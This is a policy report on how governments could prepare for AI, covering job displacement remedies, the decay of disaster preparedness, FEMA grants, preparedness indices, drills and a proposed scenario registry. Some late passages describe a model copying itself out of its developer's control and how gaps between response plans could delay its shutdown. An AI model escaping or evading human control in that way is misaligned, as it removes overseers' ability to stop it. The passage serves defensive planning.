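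The survey closed before METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the 14% probability may now be too low. If economists raised it to 50%, the expected loss from that scenario would rise from 1.4 million jobs to 5 million. But Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive. Faster progress would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement, and governments need worker support that can expand quickly if the pessimists are right.

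### What Chinese imports did to American towns

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of problems at home, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. In a 2013 paper they estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade cut household wage income by about $550 per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person.

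Import growth levelled off around 2010, but a 2021 follow-up found that the most exposed places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. Few people there moved away or found other work, so about 86% of the lost manufacturing jobs translated into a lower overall employment rate. The damage was worst in places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries.

In 2025 Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors followed individual workers and found that total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but mostly because young adults and immigrants took their first jobs there, often in low-paid services. Few former factory workers moved into those jobs. An official looking only at a town's total employment could therefore miss that the people who lost their jobs had not recovered.

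Office workers exposed to AI have advantages that factory workers hit by Chinese imports lacked. More of them have degrees, and many live in large cities with a wide range of employers. But Chinese imports hit one part of the economy, while shops, hospitals and schools kept hiring. AI could reduce hiring in many industries at once, and in that case a varied local economy would offer less protection.

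### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Long-serving workers who lose their jobs typically earn 15% to 25% less for the rest of their careers, a total loss of about $220,000, according to an older estimate from The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme. Most of the loss comes from lower pay in the next job (*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, 2005), and unemployment insurance does not cover this drop in pay. Money may not repair all the harm either. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that death rates among long-serving men in Pennsylvania rose by 50% to 100% in the year after they lost their jobs.

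The longest American attempt to help such workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to imports. Congress created it in 1962, before the job losses it was meant to address, so it is a good test of preparedness. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in its first six years. Later administrations repeatedly loosened and tightened the rules. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% the next year. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

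TAA was also far too small. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimate that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Between 2004 and 2006, TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

Economists disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it reached. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers over four years and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some government investigators approved far more applications than others, so whether a borderline group of workers got help depended partly on which investigator received its case. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained.

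Hyman's estimate is more convincing than Mathematica's because investigators were assigned almost at random, so the two groups probably didn't differ to begin with. Mathematica's participants looked for work during the 2007–09 recession, and its four-year follow-up was too short for them to recover the cost of two years in a classroom. But Hyman's method measures the effect only on borderline cases, which some investigators would approve and others would deny, and the gains faded in states that offered only short training.

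The same history shows that, before an AI shock, a programme needs guaranteed funding, rules that do not require workers to prove why they lost their jobs, and staff who can process claims within weeks. Proving the cause would be even harder with AI than with imports. An employer who stops hiring after buying an AI system may blame interest rates, and there would be no customs record to check that claim against. Leibenluft therefore thinks most help should be open to all displaced workers, with extra support for particular harms.

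### Wage insurance

Wage insurance directly addresses the largest part of the loss. If a worker's new job pays less than the old one, the government covers part of the difference for a limited time. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, paying up to half of the difference for two years without requiring them to retrain.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, among 76,500 people at about 1,000 firms. Other benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the study subtracted the change at that age among workers whose firms had been refused Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, compared with an average of $68,630 for workers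 just too young to qualify.

The subsidy worked mainly by getting people back to work sooner, and Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that eligible workers accepted worse-paid jobs. It did not help people move into growing industries, and its effect on employment had faded to zero after four years. In an earlier study of Virginia, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues found that wage insurance and TAA training might have similar long-run effects.

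The programme appears to have more than paid for itself. Per eligible worker, it paid out about $2,970 and cost $149 to administer, while the government gained about $10,818 from higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. However, earlier schemes in Canada and Germany had small or unclear effects, perhaps because they imposed deadlines or required workers to apply before starting the new job. Canada's scheme gave people only 26 weeks to find full-time work, and over 30% of the eligible Americans who found jobs took longer than that.

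### Training, shorter hours and unemployment benefits

General retraining has a poor record, but some training for particular industries has done well in randomised trials. Lawrence Katz and co-authors reviewed programmes that screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want, and help with problems such as transport. Participants earned 12% to 34% more than similar applicants who had lost the lottery for a place, mostly because they got into better-paid industries rather than just because they were more likely to work.

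These programmes would be hard to expand quickly, because they accept only a minority of applicants and depend on close links with employers. One of the most successful, Per Scholas, trains people for IT support jobs, and AI can now do much of that work. Trainers have to guess which jobs employers will still be filling in several years, and AI makes that harder.

Many European countries use short-time work, which is meant to prevent layoffs. A firm cuts everyone's hours, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's scheme during the recession after 2008 by comparing eligible firms with similar ineligible ones. Firms that used it cut hours per worker by roughly 40% and kept far more staff than they otherwise would have. But the gains disappeared when the subsidies ended. Where the fall in demand lasted, the scheme kept workers in weak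 firms and slowed the growth of stronger ones.

This is a good reason to keep short-time work for recessions. Paying a law firm to keep its staff makes sense if its customers will be back in six months, but if AI has taken over the work of its junior staff for good, the subsidy only postpones the layoffs. It could still help someone near retirement stay employed until they retire.

Unemployment insurance is the broadest protection already in place, and its payments rise automatically as people lose jobs. Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared American counties with more and less generous benefits and estimated that each dollar of benefits raised local income by about $1.90, since recipients spend the money nearby. This helps most when businesses are short of customers, and would do much less if they had plenty of customers but needed fewer staff.

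Most American states also stop unemployment benefits after 26 weeks or less, and fewer than a third of unemployed people usually receive them. These benefits generally require a work history, and TAA and wage insurance both compensate for a lost job. The early evidence on AI mostly concerns young people whom employers never hired, so none of these programmes would reach the group that seems most affected so far.

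### What wage insurance would cost

Suppose AI displaces 1 million American workers a year from jobs paying $60,000. Four in five find new work at 20% less pay, and wage insurance covers half of the $12,000 annual gap for two years. The insurance would cost $12,000 in total for each of those 800,000 people, or $9.6 billion for each year's displaced workers.

Suppose also that the subsidy gets those people back to work three months sooner. Each then earns an extra $12,000, of which the government collects a quarter, or $3,000. If half of them would otherwise have drawn $5,000 each in benefits over those three months, the government also saves an average of $2,500 per person. It therefore recovers $5,500 per person, or $4.4 billion in total, so the programme costs $5.2 billion after savings.

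Hyman, Kovak and Leive's figures would instead give a profit of $7.7 billion. The difference has two main causes. Only about half of the eligible workers in their study knew about the programme, which kept payments low. TAA also let workers draw unemployment benefits for much longer than usual, so getting them back to work saved the government more.

The middle and last columns of the table assume ten times as much displacement. In the middle column, other jobs remain as easy to find as before. In the last, only half of the displaced workers find new work, at 40% less pay, and the subsidy no longer speeds up anyone's return to work.

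| | 1 million displaced a year | 10 million, other jobs plentiful | 10 million, other jobs scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | $9.6 billion | $96 billion | $120 billion |
| Savings from quicker return to work | $4.4 billion | $44 billion | None |
| Net cost | $5.2 billion | $52 billion | $120 billion |
| Wages lost per year | $22 billion | $216 billion | $420 billion |
| Tax lost per year, at 25% of wages | $5.4 billion | $54 billion | $105 billion |

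A shock ten times as large costs ten times as much if jobs are plentiful, but 23 times as much if they are scarce. When jobs are scarce, the 5 million people who find no work get nothing from wage insurance.

The savings would probably shrink as a programme grew, because a subsidised worker who gets a job sooner may take it from someone else. Hyman, Kovak and Leive warn that their calculation leaves out this effect. Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured it in a French experiment that varied how many young jobseekers in each area got help. Some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who got no help, especially in weak labour markets and where graduates competed mainly with other graduates. An AI shock to office work could easily create both conditions.

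Tax losses grow as more workers are displaced each year. If the scenario in the last column continued for five years and nobody recovered, 25 million people would be out of work, about 15% of the labour force and in the middle of Amodei's range. Annual wages would be $2.1 trillion lower and annual tax receipts $525 billion lower, just when demand for help was highest.

Taxes on company profits would replace some of the lost revenue. If the $420 billion in the last column all became profit, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise $88 billion, most of what the government had lost. In practice companies would pay less, because they can deduct what they spend on AI and book some profits abroad. Payroll taxes fund most of Social Security, the American state pension, so the pension system would lose income even if the government as a whole did not.

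### Slowing or taxing automation

Governments could limit which businesses can buy an AI system, or tax firms that replace staff with it, to reduce the number of jobs displaced rather than compensate the workers who lose them.

The easiest change to defend is to stop subsidising automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the American tax system taxes firms' spending on labour at more than 25%, but their spending on equipment and software at only about 5%. A firm may therefore replace a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax. Bringing the two rates closer together would discourage automation that produces little, without penalising automation that makes society richer.

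A tax that goes further needs a stronger reason. One such reason is that firms ignore the harm to workers who cannot easily change occupation. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles calculated that taxing robots makes sense while such workers are still in the labour force, but that the best tax falls to zero once they retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best tax on robots at between 1% and 3.7%, which would hardly slow the spread of a technology whose price falls by much more than that each year.

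Defining what to tax is difficult because the same AI subscription can replace some tasks and help people with others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people did worse where AI replaces tasks but not where it helps with them. A tax on computing power avoids having to separate these uses, but it taxes computing for medical research as heavily as computing that leads to redundancies. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 45.9% of economists opposed such a tax.

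Import controls show that slowing a change can be expensive. The United States had the right to limit surges of Chinese goods, and Leibenluft considers its failure to do so a mistake. It used the power once, for tyres in 2009. Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry estimated that this saved at most 1,200 jobs and cost consumers about $900,000 for each, partly because importers switched to tyres from other countries. They worked at an institute that favours free trade, but even a fifth of that cost would far exceed the $12,000 of wage insurance in the example. A tax on AI in one country would have the same weakness, since foreign firms could use AI and sell the results there.

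Slowing AI also delays its benefits. In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth to be about one percentage point higher. Postponing that extra growth by a year would leave the American economy about 1%, or roughly $300 billion, smaller in each following year.

Delay protects workers if it keeps jobs from disappearing faster than people leave them. About 4 million Americans turn 65 each year. If employers cut 4 million jobs a year and every cut matched a retirement, nobody would have to be dismissed. Young people would still find fewer openings, as already seems to be happening. Slowing AI therefore does more for people who have jobs than for those looking for their first one. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, also favour managing the transition over resisting it. They would phase out work gradually, beginning with the people who produce least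 and value their jobs least.

### If there are no other jobs to move to

Nearly all of these results come from economies where most displaced workers could eventually find other work. The assumption differs between programmes:

| Measure | What it assumes | What happens if other jobs are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Some occupations are short of workers | Trained people compete for the same few openings |
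| Wage insurance | Workers can find a job at lower pay | It pays nothing to those who find none |
| Short-time work | The firm will need its staff again | The subsidy becomes permanent |
| Unemployment insurance | The next job is months away | Payments run out |
| Temporary tax on automation | Younger workers can choose safer careers | The tax has no natural end date |

In Karger and colleagues' survey, 71.8% of economists still supported retraining for workers displaced by AI. The respondents expected it to raise labour force participation by 1 percentage point in the rapid scenario, which the Forecasting Research Institute equates to 2.76 million people. But they also expected participation to fall by 3.5 points by 2030 in that scenario, so by their own estimates retraining would offset less than a third of the drop.

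Income that does not depend on having a job would still work, and there is some evidence on its effects. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though it increased part-time work. In a larger experiment, a research group backed by Sam Altman gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to work than a comparison group that received $50 a month. Such a fall does much less harm when there are not enough jobs than when employers need workers.

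An economy transformed by AI could probably afford such payments. Giving $30,000 a year to the 25 million people without work in the earlier example would cost $750 billion. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the American economy to be $11 trillion larger by 2050 than in their main forecast, so the payments would take about 7% of the extra output. Collecting the money would be harder, because a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages would have to shift towards taxing profits, consumption or wealth. That shift would be easier before the owners of AI companies became much richer and more influential.

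Public jobs are another option. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. According to Irwin and Brown, he argues that full employment also gives workers the power to demand better pay, which cash payments do not. Guaranteed work appeals to 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of economists. Economists have reason to worry about cost and pointless jobs, but their objection is weaker in the rapid scenario, where the government would be competing with private employers for fewer workers.

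### What governments and funders are doing

So far, governments have mostly invested in information, such as Britain's £10 million a year for research and the claims tracker that California helped build. In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI and jobs they leave unfilled because of it. These reports could show how much AI is reducing hiring, although companies would have to judge the cause themselves. The Trump administration has proposed to finish winding down Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the only large programme that included wage insurance.

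The OpenAI Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in March 2026 that the foundation was consulting unions, small businesses and economists about jobs and would put "substantial resources" into the most promising ideas. The foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion on all its programmes over the following year. That $1 billion would cover about a tenth of one year's subsidies in the smallest of the three wage insurance examples.

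A foundation can achieve more by testing programmes that governments could later expand. The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from people who lost their jobs at around 50, and nobody knows whether it would work for a 30-year-old paralegal. A trial that offered it to 10,000 younger workers would cost about $96 million on the terms in the example. A similar trial could test wage subsidies for first jobs, which would reach young people whom insurance against job loss doesn't cover because they haven't yet had a job.

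## Whether preparedness lasts and can be tested

Respirators, disease surveillance networks and wage insurance schemes all need money every year, and most years pass without the disaster they are meant for. A funder therefore has to estimate how long somebody will keep them working, as well as how much good they would do in an emergency. It also needs a way to test them beforehand.

### How preparations run down

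During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US national stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, roughly three-quarters of its supply. Its managers replaced few of them over the next decade. For 2012, Congress gave the stockpile $534 million, about $121 million less than the Obama administration had requested. The managers prioritized drugs and vaccines that have few other buyers, such as those against anthrax and smallpox. That choice was defensible because hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers, but it left the country with a tiny fraction of the masks it needed in 2020.

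California's decision is harder to defend. The state had spent more than $200 million on supplies including mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million respirators. Reporters from Reveal and the *Los Angeles Times* found in 2020 that the state had stopped maintaining them in 2011 to save less than $6 million a year, about 3% of what it had spent.

Preparedness budgets also shrink over time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies rose to about $940 million in 2002. By 2019 it was $675 million, about half the 2002 amount after inflation. Agencies also lose skilled staff. GAO's *FEMA Workforce*, an August 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, warns that staff cuts and poor planning may affect the disaster agency's readiness. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA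 for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning* quotes its finding that the cuts caused "a loss of leadership and institutional knowledge".

Decay can reverse the result of a benefit-cost calculation. The $10 million flood barrier that saves an average of $1 million a year for 50 years has a benefit-cost ratio of 2.6 at a 3% discount rate, assuming that the town maintains it throughout. If there is some chance each year that the town stops maintaining it, after which it protects nobody, the ratio is lower, and if that chance is high enough, the ratio falls below 1.

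| Yearly chance that upkeep ends | Chance it still works after 20 years | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 67% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 36% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.7 |

At a 10% yearly risk, a project that looked well worth building loses money. Most forecasts of returns assume the top row. The Rohini embankment in India failed after poor maintenance, which shows how wrong that assumption can be.

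Preparations against AI can also become obsolete even while their funding continues. Software that recognises this year's redesigned proteins may miss those that next year's models design. Mengesha adds that early-warning indicators need steady funding and skilled analysts, without which monitoring shrinks to "periodic check-ins" that warn nobody in time.

### A grant programme that stopped and restarted

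Even money that Congress has already approved may not reach the projects it was meant for. The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) was the largest competitive source of federal money for reducing damage before a disaster. In its first four rounds, FEMA selected 1,940 projects worth $4.6 billion. Communities had asked for more than three times the amount on offer. On 4 April 2025, FEMA announced it was ending the programme. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

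| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Twenty states sue, and FEMA tells the court that it has not ended the programme |
| August 2025 | The judge temporarily forbids FEMA to spend the money on anything else |
| 11 December 2025 | The judge rules the termination unlawful and permanently forbids it |
| 17 February 2026 | The states return to court because FEMA has not restored the programme |
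| 6 March 2026 | The judge gives FEMA 21 days to invite new applications |
| 25 March 2026 | FEMA invites applications for $1 billion |

FEMA (2026) set a deadline of 23 July for those applications. The programme exists again, but on weaker terms. The $1 billion covers two budget years, whereas each of the three previous rounds offered at least $1 billion for a single year. The ruling does not require FEMA to fund any particular project or prevent it from replacing BRIC.

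The programme was slow even before FEMA ended it. According to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), GAO found that FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. By March 2025 it had reimbursed only $62 million and closed 37 of 1,245 grants. It then awarded nothing for about a year. A mitigation project protects nobody until it is built, even if its forecast return is high. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) reports that communities had to scale back projects they had planned for years.

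The freeze extended beyond BRIC. Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* finds that FEMA approved no new money under any of its mitigation programmes after March 2025, except for projects Congress itself had named. Funding has since begun to resume. Lawrence (2026), in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*, describes $400 million available for reducing floods and nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants, while FEMA shifts responsibility to local governments. But in July 2026, 25 states sued over other preparedness and security grants. CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* reports their claim that the administration was withholding hundreds of millions of dollars to make them change their election and immigration policies.

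### Who notices when preparedness ends

Suppose a surveillance network costs $200 million a year and prevents an average of $1 billion in annual losses. The benefit is about $3 a year for each American, which is too little for anyone to campaign for. The people who would have fallen ill without the network do not know who they are. An official who closes it can show a saving of $200 million in this year's budget, while the loss may come after that official has left. Voters make this worse, since Healy and Malhotra found that they reward relief but not preparedness.

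Officials who prepare for a threat that turns out to be mild may also face a scandal. In 2009 France ordered 94 million doses of influenza vaccine and used about 6 million, and its health minister spent months defending the purchase. A minister who had ordered too few doses would have faced little criticism, because the pandemic was mild.

BRIC had defenders because its benefits were unusually concentrated in particular places. Maryland had more than $80 million at stake, including flood works in Crisfield and South Baltimore, according to Bureaucracy Times. A programme that improves hospital ventilation everywhere, or keeps vaccine factories idle but ready, has no comparable group of places that would sue to defend it.

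Disasters temporarily remove these obstacles, so funding tends to come afterwards. Between the 2010 and 2018 budget years, FEMA committed more than $11 billion to reducing future damage, and awarded about 88% of it through programmes that open only after a disaster (GAO 2021). If AI resilience followed the same pattern, most of the money would come after the first serious attack.

Preparedness tends to last longer when its funding doesn't need repeated approval or when people use the equipment regularly. Finland pays for its emergency stockpiles largely through a levy on energy instead of annual budget decisions, and in March 2020 it could open stores of masks that it had kept for years. Building codes last because each builder pays a little and nobody has to renew a grant. Equipment that people use every day also tends to stay in order, which is a reason to fund air filters in schools and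 reusable respirators that hospital staff wear in ordinary influenza seasons. A foundation that can't create a levy can still set aside money for upkeep when it pays for equipment.

### Building behind the levee

Protection can also attract people into danger. The geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that levees encourage building on flood plains, and researchers now call this the levee effect. Suppose a town has a 1 in 10 chance of flooding each year and each flood costs $10 million, so the expected annual loss is $1 million. A levee cuts the chance to 1 in 100 and the expected loss to $100,000. If the town then grows tenfold on the protected land, the expected loss returns to $1 million, but now from a rare flood costing $100 million. The new residents have gained homes and jobs, but the levee has not made the town safer in the way its planners expected.

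New Orleans shows how a benefit-cost ratio can hide this. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the Army Corps of Engineers planned stronger levees for the city. The planning researcher Raymond Burby reported in 2006 that 79% of the benefits the Corps counted came from development that the levees would make possible. Many of the new homes stood on low land that flooded when the levees failed in Hurricane Katrina.

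Better evidence comes from the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, where a levee has protected one bank since the 1960s, but only some stretches have been well maintained. In a 2020 study, Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues compared areas with different amounts of protection. Population had grown fastest where protection was strongest, and in the 2017 flood the death rate was lower in the less protected areas, where people may have stayed better prepared. But the study covered only four areas, and people might have moved to the protected towns for other reasons.

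Protection does not always have this effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that compulsory seat belt laws in American states reduced deaths, with no significant sign of the extra risk-taking that some economists had expected from drivers. Levees probably differ because a whole town can respond to them over decades, and developers and local governments make money from the change.

### Whether resilience could weaken control of AI

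Resilience spending could increase risk in two ways. The first, which is closest to the levee effect, is by increasing exposure. A hospital that trusts its backups may let AI agents run more of its equipment, so a failure that gets past the backups does more harm. The second is by leading governments and companies to relax controls on AI systems because society seems ready to cope.

Some relaxation of prevention would be rational. If preparations halve the loss from an attack, each cut in its chance saves half as much. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI system with some hacking ability might be a lower priority in a country that is resilient to cyberattacks. But officials could relax too far. Suppose an attack has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $1 trillion, so the expected annual loss is $10 billion. Preparations that cut the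 damage by 30% lower it to $7 billion. If officials then let the chance rise to 1.5%, the expected loss becomes $10.5 billion, which is more than if the country had never prepared.

Controls at the source also protect against more dangers than any set of preparations. If a developer releases a model because one country has good hospitals, attackers in countries without them can use it too, and good hospitals cannot stop a model that escapes human control. The developer could not undo the release if it had published the weights.

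Nobody has measured whether AI resilience has this effect. The closest evidence concerns climate change, where campaigners once feared that talking about adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions. In experiments that Amanda Carrico and colleagues published in 2015, Americans who read about adaptation did not, on the whole, become less supportive of emissions cuts. But AI controls depend more on companies than on public opinion, and companies have a commercial reason to argue that society can cope.

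Competition among AI developers is a better-documented pressure to relax safeguards than the levee effect. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would let a developer lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same capability threshold without them. That pressure would exist even if nobody spent anything on resilience. The risk of a levee effect is therefore a reason to keep decisions about releasing models separate from claims about national readiness, but a weak reason to withhold resilience funding from hospitals.

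### Indices of AI preparedness

Officials who wanted to relax controls in well-prepared countries would need to know which countries are well prepared. The best-known measure is the AI Preparedness Index, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published for 174 countries in 2024. It scores each country from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, on skills and labour market policy, on innovation and links to the world economy, and on regulation and ethics. Singapore scored highest at 0.80, and the United States scored 0.77.

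The IMF built the index mainly to show which economies are ready to adopt AI and gain from it. It covers some protection against job losses, including how many people the social safety net reaches, but it does not measure readiness for an engineered virus. A country can score well partly because it will adopt AI quickly, which increases its exposure. The Global Health Security Index had a similar flaw because it gave points for open borders.

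Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to measure resilience to harm in three parts. Vulnerability covers conditions that leave a society open to harm, such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the society can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as security standards and rules on DNA orders. Assessors choose measurable indicators for each part, with separate sets for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks.

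Applying the indicators to Australia showed how much plans and practice can differ. Australia was in the top tier of a UN agency's cybersecurity index, and 70% of its businesses reported taking preventive measures, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had trained staff for chemical or biological incidents in the previous year. Some of the indicators were very rough. For example, the number of Australians on GitHub, a code-sharing site, stood in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. Claude, an AI model, graded the country's health plan for chemical and biological incidents against a NATO standard and gave it a B−.

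Both measures repeat errors that made the health rankings poor predictors:

| Error in the health rankings | IMF index | Gandhi and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Counting capacity on paper | Mostly counts resources and rules, though it includes the quality of government | Counts plans and standards, but also some evidence of practice |
| Using wealth as a stand-in | Scores are much higher in rich countries | Includes national income as an indicator of vulnerability |
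| Averaging strengths with weaknesses | One overall score | No overall score in the Australian trial |
| No check against outcomes | None for harm from AI | None, and no baseline for what counts as good |

The framework is better on the first and third points. But much of its Australian data on biological threats comes from the Global Health Security Index, so it inherits those errors. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline and fairly describe the framework as a preliminary input to planning. It did usefully reveal some gaps, such as the lack of any requirement to screen DNA orders, which a health ministry could act on without knowing the country's rank.

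National scores also don't show differences within a country. GAO found that American states' assessments of their own disaster response varied widely, and officials described struggling rural areas in well-resourced states.

Researchers could test these measures without waiting for an AI catastrophe. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and cost Australia more than A$1 billion. If cyber resilience scores are valid, high-scoring countries should have restored their airlines and hospitals sooner, after adjusting for how many of these used the software. The test would provide little evidence about biological threats, but a score that failed it would not deserve much trust for more damaging cyberattacks.

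### Testing performance

Because few resilience measures have been tested against AI risks, Bengio and colleagues describe a repeating cycle of forecasting a problem, piloting a measure, evaluating it and monitoring it after deployment. Emergency planners and bank regulators already have methods that could be used for the evaluation step.

Unannounced drills show what people do without time to rehearse. Between December 2015 and May 2016, New York City ran 95 drills in which a person walked into an emergency department and described symptoms and travel that suggested measles or MERS. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the drills. The median time to isolation was 8.5 minutes, but the longest was 57 minutes. A score based on written procedures could not have shown which hospitals would fail. The researchers who placed disguised DNA orders with 38 suppliers used the same approach,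 and learned more about screening than they could have from the industry's market share.

A funder could test a surveillance network in this way too. Someone could add a harmless, marked piece of genetic material to a city's wastewater without telling the laboratory, then time how long a warning takes to reach an official who can act on it.

Drills help only if someone is required to fix the problems they reveal. In 2019 US agencies rehearsed an influenza pandemic that began in China. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, exposed confusion over who was in charge and shortages of protective equipment, and both problems returned in 2020. South Korea's rehearsal in December 2019 was more useful because the law and the test manufacturers were already in place.

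A stress test estimates how an organisation would cope with a specified shock. In 2009 American regulators calculated the losses that 19 large banks would suffer in a deeper recession, and told 10 of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The method also suits unemployment offices. In early 2020 new weekly claims in the United States rose from about 200,000 to more than 6 million, and many people waited weeks for payment. A state could send its computer system dummy claims at ten times the normal volume and see which parts fail.

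The result of a stress test depends on how severe the imagined shock is. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test in July 2010, and four months later the government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks. Officials have an interest in choosing a mild scenario, so someone else should choose it.

Timed targets measure speed, which matters a great deal in an epidemic that doubles every three days. In 2021 the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives proposed a target called 7-1-7, under which health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete the first steps of the response within another seven. When researchers applied it to 41 past outbreaks in five countries, only 11 met all three parts. That is a poor result, but timing the steps separately shows each country which one was slow.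 A comparable target for respirators might be to fit them on 90% of a hospital's staff within a week of an alarm.

Preparations that pass when tested separately may still fail when they are needed together. Bengio and colleagues recount that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Some drills therefore need to involve several organisations at once. Drill results can also reveal weaknesses to attackers, so it would be sensible to publish whether an organisation passed and give the details only to those who must fix them.

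### Registering plans before a crisis

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find gaps between organisations. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, giving the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The plans would follow a standard format and carry a date, so the authority could compare them and point out conflicts.

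One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Suppose the developer plans to notify cloud companies once it has confirmed the copy, which takes three days, and a cloud company plans to shut down the servers within an hour of being notified. Each plan looks sound, but together they leave the copy running for three days. A registry would reveal this gap before an incident, and the developer could agree to send a provisional warning on the first day.

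Companies have reasons to stay vague, because a written trigger limits what their managers can do later and reveals their thinking to regulators and rivals. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Firms might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The registry could start small, with a set of scenarios, some willing organisations, a reviewer and regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their response. One country or a few companies could begin without a global agreement.

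Mengesha acknowledges several ways it could fail. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios. Organisations could file detailed plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they are. Companies could press for a narrow list of threats, while officials could press for a long one that expands their powers.

Empty filing is the most serious of these problems, because the same error put the United States at the top of the health rankings. Rewarding the quality of a plan could lead companies to improve the document without improving their response. But a dated plan with a stated time and action is easy to test. The authority could send a developer an unannounced simulated alert at a random hour and compare what its staff did with what the company had filed. Lighter regulation and the return of the bond could then depend on the result of the drill.
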